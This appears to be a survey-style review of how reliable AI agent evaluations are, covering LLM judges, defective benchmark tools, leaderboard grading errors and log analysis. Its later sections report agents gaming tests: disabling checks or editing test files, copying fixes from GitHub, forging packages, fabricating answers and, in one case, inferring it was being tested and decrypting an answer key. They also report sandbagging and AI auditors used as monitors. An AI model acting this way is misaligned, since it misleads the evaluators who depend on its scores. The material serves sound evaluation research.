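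### Planted errors in agent transcripts

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built by researchers at RAND that alters graded examples and checks whether a judge responds as it should. Some alterations reverse the correct verdict, for example by rewriting a response so that it violates the rubric. Others should make no difference, such as adding spaces and blank lines, paraphrasing the response, or changing its length but not its content. The tool also resubmits identical copies to measure consistency. For agents, one model plans edits to a transcript and another makes them, either to introduce a violation or to bring the transcript into line with the rubric.

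Dev and colleagues tested four judges on 16 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. Of the 16 transcripts with planted violations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each graded 14 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded 11. Of the corrected transcripts, Gemini graded 12 correctly and the other three graded 15 each. Claude tended to miss violations and Gemini tended to flag violations that had been removed, but each difference rests on three transcripts. People had to edit 14 of the 16 planted violations, largely because safety training interfered with the edits made by the model.

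On two of the other three benchmarks, the judges scored lowest on changes of layout, and Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. The results for unchanged copies weaken this conclusion. On a set of student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges averaged 35 to 53% on the three layout tests but only 38% on unchanged essays, so they were apparently poor at assigning the expected score even when the layout stayed the same. On HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests, they averaged 50 to 62% with altered layouts and 68% on unchanged copies, so formatting may have had some effect there. Each test used about ten examples.

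Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest of the four judges and tied with GPT-4o for the best overall accuracy on the agent transcripts.

### Replacing and combining judges

Companies regularly replace their models, so evaluators may have to change judges partway through a series of evaluations. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a clear gain in accuracy after correction for multiple testing. Both gains were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up, including a rise from 46% to 62% on LLMBar. No judge was best on all four datasets. Judges with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts, because they can make mistakes on different items.

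A judge with the same name can give different results later. Li resubmitted 100 patches within days of the original run, and the three judges repeated 86 to 91% of their verdicts. The changed verdicts could come from random variation or from unannounced changes by the provider. The repeat rate in Im's study was higher, at 98.2%, but the judge there passed nearly everything. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* reports that repeated evaluation of the same set-up on LiveMCPBench, a tool-use benchmark with a judge, changed the overall score by 18.9 points.

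A jury of several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different ones. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B vote repeatedly on each LLMBar question, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in repeated votes from Qwen3 judges was at least 0.94, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first one. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

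Li's results on two benchmarks show that whether combining judges helps depends on the direction of their errors. On SWE-bench, all three judges were lenient towards the stronger agents, and a majority vote had an average comparison error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. On tau-bench, GPT-6 Sol was biased in the opposite direction from the other three judges. Requiring three of the four to accept a conversation reduced the error to 2.7 points on the airline tasks and 0.5 on the retail tasks. Li tried this rule after seeing the individual results, and it was sensitive to how ties were counted. When two of the four votes were enough to pass, the judges overstated the retail gap by 8.3 points.

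## Testing whether tools do what they tell the agent

Tests, database comparisons and judges all depend on the tools the agent used. In a simulated environment, a tool call should change something and return a message that describes the change. The grader then examines either the resulting state or the message. If a tool reports a change it did not make, the agent plans its next steps on false information, and the grader may score the run on it too. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, because the fault occurs every time.

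Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested the tools of four benchmarks: tau2-bench, MedAgentBench (hospital records), AgentDojo (resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool results) and MM-ToolSandbox (tasks that involve images). They found that none of the 27 fault categories published in three earlier schemes for auditing benchmarks covered a tool that reports success without making the change. *AgentSuite*, an auditing platform from 2026, does check for wrong tool results.

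### A contract for each tool

Bellibatlu and colleagues borrowed their method from software engineering. For each tool, a person or a language model writes a contract, a list of conditions (called clauses) that a program can check. The clauses come mainly from text the agent can see, such as the tool's description, and each cites its source. They cover what must be true before a call, what the call should change, what it should leave alone and which arguments should make a difference.

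A checker then builds a fresh environment and saves snapshots of its state before and after calling the tool. It repeats this with inputs that satisfy every requirement, inputs that break one of them, and sets of inputs that differ in a single argument. It compares the snapshots and the tool's message with the contract and marks each clause as conforming, violated or untestable. A person reads the source code before counting a violation as a defect.

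The method distinguishes six kinds of defect. The first four occurred in the published benchmarks, and the last two occurred only in tests with planted faults.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success without making the change | MedAgentBench confirms a new record that does not exist |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts even when a stated requirement fails | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended phone line |
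| Ignored argument | Changing an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state | AgentDojo's car-rental tool repeats the end time in its message but does not store it |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the expected changes and omits others | Cancelling a flight booking in tau2-bench does not free the seats |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls produces a state that should be impossible | None found |
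| Reset leak | Changes from one run survive a reset of the environment | None found |

The phone-line defect is in `refuel_data`, a tool in tau2-bench's telecom tasks that adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active and that the customer owns it. To test the first check alone, the checker searched the simulated records for a customer who owned an inactive line. It found customer C1003, whose line L1009 had the status "Suspended", and requested 40 GB for that line.

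A correct tool would have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, this one raised the line's additional data from 0 to 40 GB, created a draft bill for $80, and reported success. The code for the check is still in the file, but it is commented out, so it doesn't run.

### MedAgentBench's missing writes

Agents in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) work with a simulated hospital record system. They send GET requests to read records and POST requests to create them, for example to document a blood-pressure reading or order a drug. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, so the benchmark sends it only the GET requests to avoid restarting it for each of the 300 tasks.

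When an agent sends a POST request, the harness checks only that the data is valid JSON. It then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", although no record has changed. Jiang and colleagues describe this shortcut in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

The grader relies on the same message. For the half of the tasks that require an action, it checks for the success message in the conversation and checks the contents of the request. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 90 of the 150 action graders also read the stored records, but none checks for the record the agent was supposed to create. The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.3% across 12 models, therefore measure how often an agent composed the right request.

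That is a useful skill to measure, since an order with the wrong dose still fails. However, the benchmark may penalise careful agents. An agent that reads the record back to check its work will not find the order, and may reasonably conclude that it failed. Trying again uses up some of the eight rounds allowed per task.

*PhysicianBench* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar record system, runs each task on its own server in an isolated container, where agents can create orders.

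### How common the defects are

Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects in the 34 tools of their main audit, as well as the fault in MedAgentBench's grader. These numbers do not give a defect rate for benchmarks in general. The team included tau2-bench and MedAgentBench because it already knew of defects there, and it audited only some of the tools in the other two benchmarks.

An audit of all 25 AgentDojo tools that change the environment's state found that at least five differ from their descriptions. Another 17 passed, and three crashed the checker. Reading the code of one of those three showed that it has no means of sending email, although its description states that it emails new participants in a calendar event.

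The team already knew of or suspected four of the five defects. The fifth, in AgentDojo's tool for cancelling a calendar event, was new. According to the tool's description, a cancelled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but the tools for listing and searching events still return it. An agent that checks the calendar afterwards could therefore think the cancellation had failed.

The 17 passes are weak evidence that those tools are sound. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted faults in real tools, the checker caught only 11 of the 44 it could score. In 29 of the 33 misses, a clause covered the fault but no test call exposed it, either because no call reached the altered code or because the alteration had no visible effect. Catching those faults would require test calls that put the tools in more varied situations, rather than more clauses.

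False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 of the checker's flags on planted faults were correct, but it flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects. A much simpler scan of the source code for suspicious patterns, such as a commented-out check, found 14 of the 17 places with confirmed defects. Several of the scan's patterns came from defects the team already knew about, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar code.

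### What the defects do to scores

A defect affects a score only if an agent triggers it and the grader's verdict changes as a result. The full generated set has 2,285 telecom tasks, compared with about 114 in the tau2-bench paper. In 1,135 of the 2,285, the grader reads something that the `refuel_data` defect could alter. But no reference solution triggers the defect, because all 1,120 that use the tool call it on an active line.

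To trigger the fault, Bellibatlu and colleagues then changed the 1,120 reference solutions so that each one suspends the line before the refuel and reactivates it afterwards. The grader gave every run full reward with the faulty tool, but every run failed with a repaired tool that refuses to refuel a suspended line. The grader therefore cannot detect the fault when an agent triggers it.

The team had no agent trajectories to replay, so it doesn't know how often real agents refuel a suspended line. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A working check would stop an agent from refuelling the line, but the error message might also prompt the agent to reactivate the line and try again.

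The unreleased airline seats are even less likely to affect scores. No reference solution triggers that defect either, and the same faulty tool produces the expected database. If the agent and the reference solution both made and cancelled the same booking, both databases would contain the same error and still match. Neither tau2-bench defect is therefore a reason to adjust a published score.

### When a simplification is harmless

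All simulated environments leave things out, so an auditor needs a way to tell a reasonable shortcut from a defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues consider a simplification harmless if the text available to the agent discloses it. Disclosing it only in a code comment or a paper is not enough. Maintainers can fix a mismatch by changing either the code or the description.

Under this rule, a tool may do less than a real system as long as its description doesn't overstate what it does. For example, tau2-bench's tool for changing a flight doesn't update the number of free seats, but its description doesn't mention seat counts. The cancellation tool, which leaves seats taken, is a borderline case because the expectation that it should free them comes from a maintainer's log message that agents never see.

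The rule identifies misleading interfaces, which are not always the ones that affect scores. AgentDojo's car-rental tool breaks the rule, but none of the benchmark's tasks requires that tool. MedAgentBench could satisfy the rule by stating in its prompt that the harness does not carry out writes, but the benchmark still could not test whether an agent can change a record.

### Live services that ignore part of a request

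Real services can also mislead agents. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. One people-search service found 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the request used the service's own code, `vp`. It found none when the request used `vice_president`, but still reported success. When the request gave the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service again reported success but returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter.

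Whether a bad request produced an error depended on how the service published its rules. When the allowed values were in a machine-readable schema, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When they were only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed without an error. An intermediary that checks requests against the schema raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the vendors deserve little credit for them. The research team is affiliated with the company that runs this intermediary.

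Agents rarely recovered from these silent failures. In 94 test conversations that ended with an empty result, agents told the user that no matching records existed in 41% of cases and invented a figure in 12%. Eleven agents tried another value, and none found the right one. For one parameter whose description gave only one example, the models chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts, but in none of 89 after the team added the full list of values to the schema. An evaluation that used the original description would have recorded 88 agent failures that one line of documentation could prevent.

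Scientific databases have similar problems. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 biomedical tools, most often missing data. Fifty-two arose in the database's API, the interface other programs use to access it, and 25 in the code that connects the API to the agent. The researchers tested faults they already suspected, so the 91 cases do not show how often such tools fail in ordinary use.

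### Search tools that can refuse

A typical search tool returns the passages that best match a query even if none contains the answer, so the agent has to notice when the results are irrelevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens if the tool refuses instead.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the passages containing the answer so that the agent could not find it by searching. The refusing tool then returned no passages, only a short code, the explanation "No reliable results were found for this query" and a warning that the index might lack the information. The agents were not told in advance that the tool could refuse. A reply of "unknown" or an equivalent counted as an abstention.

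The table gives the averages for the two sets of questions. The remaining runs ended with either a correct answer from memory or no answer.

| Agent's model | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, refusing tool | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, refusing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
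| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

The refusal raised the average abstention rate of the two Qwen models from 23% to 97%, but hardly affected the two strongest Claude models. This one sentence from the search tool also changed which agent an evaluator would pick as the least likely to make up answers. With the ordinary tool, Sonnet 5.5 gave the fewest wrong answers of the six, partly because about a quarter of its runs ended without an answer. With the refusing tool, it came fourth, behind both Qwen models and Haiku.

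Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't necessarily disobey an instruction by answering from memory, since the refusal reported that the search had failed but did not forbid this. Their answers were correct for 39% of the questions. Those answers are successes if the evaluation is meant to measure helpfulness, but failures if it is meant to measure whether agents rely on the documents. With the ordinary tool, an explicit instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence raised the two models' abstention rate to 17%, still far below that of the Qwen models with the refusing tool.

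Search-R1 is a small model trained to search, using a reward that gave no credit for "unknown". After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes's father was. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested eight types of tool failure in 16 domains and found that whether agents made up values depended mainly on whether the tool signalled the failure.

Haiku's abstention rate rose from 57% to 81% when the tool's refusal also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". A warning that the results might be irrelevant had little effect when the tool still returned the passages.

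These results show what perfect refusal could achieve, because the experimenters knew which answers were missing, whereas a real tool would have to detect this itself. Their simplest detector, which used only the search engine's relevance scores, refused at least once on 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other when tested with Qwen3-8B. A language model that checked the passages refused at least once on 61% and 71%, but it also refused on 28% and 36% of the questions that the index could answer.

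### What replaced unstable live APIs

Live services used in an evaluation can also change or disappear, as packages and web pages did under the tasks in Terminal-Bench. ToolBench, an early benchmark, used more than 16,000 public APIs. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested them in early 2024 for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Agents scored lower than in the original ToolBench paper, and deliberately disabling some of the working tools lowered scores further.

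Guo and colleagues put a virtual server between the agent and the APIs. The server first checks for a saved response to the same call, then tries the real API, and if that fails, uses GPT-4 Turbo to write a response based on the documentation and up to five real examples. This keeps the benchmark running, but the invented responses may be unrealistic. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) reports a significant gap between simulated and real responses, and introduces models trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs.

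A simulator that follows a tool's documentation will not reproduce faults that the documentation omits. Li, Guo and colleagues point out, for example, that no documentation mentions that a service will silently discard a filter. An agent can therefore look more robust in a simulation than it would be with the real service.

Simulators also have trouble keeping track of changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models a tool's code, the complete starting state and a call, and asked them to predict the tool's message and the new state. The models almost always predicted the state correctly when the call should change nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it should change something. For four of the models, when a call involved three or more changes and the predicted state was wrong, the message was still exactly right at least half the time. An agent in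 such a simulation would see a normal confirmation even though the state was wrong, much like the phantom and partial effects in hand-written tools.

The test counted a single wrong field as a failure, and some fields were timestamps that no model could predict. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Even so, the results are a reason not to let a language model maintain state that a grader will later inspect.

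Most newer benchmarks use tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) presents MCP as a stable alternative to the older APIs, but the data behind a standard interface can still change. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated recorded calls on 113 live MCP servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% had the same effect as before, and nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. The share of identical results was 90% for software-development tools and 19 to 25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results, so live scoring would affect some topics far more than others.

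Kamiński and colleagues therefore record each task's tool results once and replay them to every agent. All agents face the same environment, but an agent that makes a reasonable call nobody recorded gets an error. People who reviewed one model's 750 results agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes but only 74% of its verdicts overall, so most disagreements were over runs the grader had failed. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) notes that a simple store of saved responses can also become inconsistent, because it gives the same answer to a repeated query even if the agent has changed the data in between.

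To keep track of such changes, *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses a language model to turn recorded calls into a program that imitates each tool. The program stores its state between calls, so the same input always leads to the same change. But it can contain any of the defects that Bellibatlu and colleagues found in hand-written tools, so it needs the same kind of testing.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does some of this testing before any agent runs. Its environments change during a task. For example, a clinic appointment may move to another location after the agent has read the original one. Automatic checks confirm that the change happens at the right moment and nowhere else, that a scripted agent can still complete the task, and that the grader can tell correct behaviour from incorrect. After each run, separate code checks the verdict against the saved evidence.

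In the clinic task, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, and in 15 of 16 when it showed the current location. An evaluator could not have attributed the 16 failures to the agent without evidence that the location had changed on time and that the page had reached the model. However, when the team tested the checks on saved evidence, they caught only 25 of 39 deliberately corrupted records from an outside source.

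## Recomputing published results from their logs

Some leaderboards publish the trajectories behind their scores. Anyone can use these records to regrade old runs, add up what they cost, or read how an agent reached its answer, without running an agent. This can reveal faults that a review of tasks and tools would miss, such as a harness that skips some runs when applying a sound grading rule or stores the results incorrectly.

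Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, checked two public leaderboards this way, the tau2-bench leaderboard and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). A group led by Princeton researchers built HAL to run many agents in a shared harness and report their costs. Liu found four errors, each of which had produced a believable number.

### Runs that never reached the grader

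HAL ran nine models on tau-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to this benchmark, and the Generalist, which HAL also uses on other benchmarks. Liu compared the scaffolds on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's published success rate was 0.30, 13 percentage points below Tool-Calling's, and it was lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold makes agents much less accurate.

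The gap came from how the Generalist ends a conversation. tau-bench compares the databases only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless it has already made a transfer, the stop signal usually doesn't come, so the grader doesn't run and the harness stores a reward of 0. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

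Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions on a fresh database and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed. Almost all of the original 13-point gap between the two agents was therefore differential error. By the benchmark's rule, the harness had counted only about 70% of the Generalist's successes (0.30/0.43) but nearly all of Tool-Calling's.

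The missing grades also distorted comparisons between models in the same scaffold. In the Generalist scaffold, grading every run raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points and o4-mini's by 20. As a result, o4-mini went from 2 points behind GPT-4.1 in the published scores to 11 points ahead in the complete ones. Across all 27 of the benchmark's archived runs in the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings reversed.

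The Generalist still scores lower than Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points. Each model's Generalist score comes from only 40 to 82 conversations, too few to establish such small differences.

The corrected rate of 0.43 is still affected by a weakness in tau-bench's grading. Most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, where the comparison passes even an agent that does nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's success rate rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu confirmed that the agent had made the required change in all 23 additional passes on those tasks. The correction therefore makes the two scaffolds' rates comparable, but it doesn't show that the Generalist served 43% of customers well.

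Liu also tested the replay on runs that the original grader had scored. Replaying only the agent's actions gave the same reward for 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, the replay failed a run that the original grader had passed, so the replay is more likely to understate the Generalist's performance than to overstate it.

### Model calls counted twice

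HAL's charts plot accuracy against cost, so an inflated cost can make an agent look like worse value than it is. The harness logs some model calls twice, once as a call to a wrapper library and again as the wrapper's call to the model's provider. Both entries carry the same token counts, and HAL's cost column included both, so it counted the cost of these calls twice.

Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the correct token count and 46 had the correct one. For example, the leaderboard lists a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning on the 50 airline tasks, but the run cost $74.99. Both are plausible prices for 50 conversations with an expensive model.

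HAL doubled some costs but not others, depending on the scaffold and the provider, which can distort comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs in the simplest scaffold had the correct cost, while most runs in the other two scaffolds showed about twice their actual cost. If the simplest scaffold cost $20 and another cost $30 but had its cost doubled, the chart would show $20 and $60, so the second would appear to cost three times as much as the first instead of 1.5 times.

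HAL's team removed duplicate calls from the transcripts for its own log analysis, but the code for the cost column still included the duplicates.

### The answer key in the agent's record

tau-bench's grader finds the expected database by replaying the reference solution in the environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to a list, including the grader's, and HAL saves that list as the agent's actions. Liu compared the lists with the agents' tool calls in the raw logs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

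This error does not change the scores, but it misleads anyone who uses the records. Researchers who count an agent's actions also count some of the grader's, and developers who train a model on the records train it partly on the answer key. For tasks with at least two reference actions that read or change data, Liu replayed the stored lists of actions and got the recorded reward in 70% of cases. After removing the grader's actions, Liu got it in 92%.

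Deleting the reference actions only from the end of each list misses some of them. When the Generalist transfers a customer, the harness adds the closing message after the grader has run, which leaves the grader's actions in the middle. In a first analysis, published in September 2026, Liu checked only the end of each record and wrongly classed 73 Generalist runs as ungraded. Liu corrected this in November, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

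### Old runs under new grading code

When an update improves tau2-bench's grading code, users can re-grade saved trajectories to keep old results comparable with new ones. Liu re-graded public files under four versions of the code. The scores changed for different reasons on the three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | What changed | Effect on scores | Warning to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Fixes to the grading code | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions changed order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth | The release notes said old and new scores were not comparable |
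| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points | The release notes listed the new criteria but did not mention comparability |
| Telecom | The re-grading command misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | The command warned about individual tool calls but reported no error |

The older banking and airline criteria contained mistakes, so the changes may well have made the grading more accurate. But re-graded scores and older ones were measured differently, even if a leaderboard shows them in the same column. On the airline tasks, the new criteria reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

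The recomputed telecom scores were wrong. In these tasks the customer also has tools, such as phone settings, and in "solo mode" the agent operates them. The re-grading command detects solo mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to them failed. A recent version of the command continues after such failures so that old files remain usable, so it graded an environment that lacked the agent's changes. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

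### What remains uncorrected

Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive, replied on 7 October, and added notices to the leaderboard. The notices say that the published costs are too high by varying amounts, that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and that users of the trajectories should remove the reference actions.

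As of 3 November, the scores, costs and archived records had not changed. Anyone who downloaded the records earlier, or who finds a copied score in a paper, won't see the notices. The maintainers of tau-bench and tau2-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval. Version 2.0.0 of tau2-bench lists its results separately from older ones, with a warning against comparing them.

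Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because many of them also grade only after a formal ending, log calls at several levels, and update their graders while keeping old results. Liu checked only two leaderboards and infers the rest from these shared practices. Many of the others would be hard to check for ungraded runs. Liu cites a study in which Masters and colleagues examined 50 code repositories and found that none reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

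### Passes that came from finding the answer

Regrading a run doesn't help when the final answer is right but the agent copied it. Someone has to read the trajectory to see where the answer came from.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language model to search its own evaluation logs for cheating and had people confirm each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 submitted answers it had found online in three cases and o3 did so in one. In two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed after reading a later version of the code that contained the fix. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software.

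CAISI distinguishes this from gaming the grader, where an agent passes the automatic check without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks this way, for example by disabling a check in the program instead of fixing the bug. On 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities, several models caused the required effect on the target server without using the vulnerability. Models often found the same loophole in the same task, which suggests that fixing a few tasks would prevent many of these passes.

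Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some edited SWE-bench's test files, which had no effect because the grader restores them. These attempts don't raise a model's score, though they may reveal something about its conduct.

Code repositories can also leak answers through their history, because a copy made for an old bug may include later changes, including the fix. In *DeepSWE*, a talk for Datacurve, Shi (2026) reported that agents tried to recover a fix this way in 25% of runs with Claude Opus 4.6, 18% with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1% with Gemini models. Datacurve saw no attempts by GPT models. Shi did not say how many runs were counted or how many attempts succeeded, so these figures can't be used to correct any model's score.

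The largest reported effect comes from SWE-Bench Pro. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Counting all 351 as failures would have lowered its score by 48 percentage points, but blocking access lowered it by only about 16 points, or 114 tasks. A log can prove that an agent copied a fix, but only a new run without the leak can show whether the agent could have written one itself.

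A separate repair by Zheng and colleagues, which Dan and colleagues cite, gave a similar result. When they blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs would produce changes in both directions, so most of the 186 lost passes probably depended on the leaks.

The reported frequencies range from under 1% to almost half, partly because the researchers counted different things.

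| Benchmark | Model | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3 | Passes after reading a later version of the code | 2 of 498 tasks (0.4%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original version | One leading model | Passes with a copied solution | 351 of 731 tasks (48%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, with open internet access | Claude Opus 5 | Runs that downloaded the task's own repository | 25 of 642 runs (3.9%) |
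| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers taken from benchmark materials | 11 of 1,266 questions (0.9%) |

For coding tasks, the main remedy is to remove the leaks before the run. Dan and colleagues deleted the later history from each repository and blocked all internet access except the connection to the model. Datacurve also trimmed the history in DeepSWE v1.1.

Cutting off the internet led some agents to try other shortcuts. In a few runs, agents could not download a software package that their solution needed, so they forged one outside their patch. These solutions passed the tests in the agent's own environment but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy, which lacked the forged files. A forgery inside the patch would survive this step, so the researchers also inspect the patches. Neither measure helps if a model memorised the fix in training.

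### An agent that found the answer key

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, so its users can't block internet access. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports that in Anthropic's evaluation of the model, most of the leaked answers came from public pages, such as papers and blog posts, that discussed the questions.

In two of the 11 cases, after long searches, the model inferred from the style of the question that it might be taking a test. It then worked out which test, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. The Decoder reports that the model decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions.

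These cases could have raised the score by at most 0.9 percentage points, but their rate depends on the set-up. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports a rate of 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% for a single agent. The teams used more tokens, so they had more chances to come across leaked material. One of the two unusual cases used 40.5 million tokens. Evaluators who give agents larger token budgets should therefore expect them to find leaked material more often, even if the model and questions stay the same.

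### The argument for reading logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail can't support the conclusions people draw from benchmarks. Buyers and regulators usually want to infer that an agent has an ability, that the ability will carry over to real use, and that the agent will be safe to deploy. But an agent that fails a coding task because of a small typing error would get the same score of 0 as one that fails because it deleted part of the project.

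Their main example is again tau-bench's airline set. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two judges then read the logs and the reference solutions, and people checked the results. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine reference solutions that conflicted with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight faults in the database or grading. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

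This near-doubling comes almost entirely from the choice of tasks. For the two averages to be consistent, pass^5 on the removed tasks must have been about 1.6%, and removing the half of a test that nearly everyone fails roughly doubles the average score. The search was also designed to find only unfairly hard tasks, so the 40.0% is probably fairer to the agents than the original figure but could still be too high.

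The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the forged packages appeared only after the designers had blocked another shortcut. How an agent succeeds also matters because evaluators use benchmarks to predict performance on new problems, and copying a published fix doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

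Some evaluators already analyse logs as part of their quality control. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses a Cybench run to show how evaluators can check whether an evaluation worked as intended. NIST (2025), the US standards institute that houses CAISI, encourages other evaluators to look for cheating in their logs and share what they find.

However, publishing logs is not enough. Several advocates of log analysis also built HAL and released its trajectories, but an outsider discovered that half of the Generalist's runs had no grade. Liu adds that logs must identify who performed each action. Otherwise, a judge reading HAL's airline records could credit an agent with the grader's work.

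### False alarms

Large evaluations produce more text than people can read, so evaluators usually have a language model read the logs. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) created the MALT dataset to test how well this works. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, an agent bypassed or ignored the task's rules to get a better score (reward hacking) without being prompted to. People also confirmed that 1,014 runs were harmless. The best models caught 80 to 90% of the misbehaviour when their threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless runs.

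*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A November 2026 OpenTools news article, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports a 98% detection rate for GPT-5 on reward hacking, and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

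An auditor that detects 98% of cheating can raise very different numbers of false alarms, depending on how common cheating is. The table shows what this auditor would flag in 10,000 runs if its false-alarm rate were 5%.

| Runs with cheating | Cheating runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,450 | 375 | 87% |
| 3.3% | 323 | 484 | 40% |
| 0.4% | 39 | 498 | 7% |

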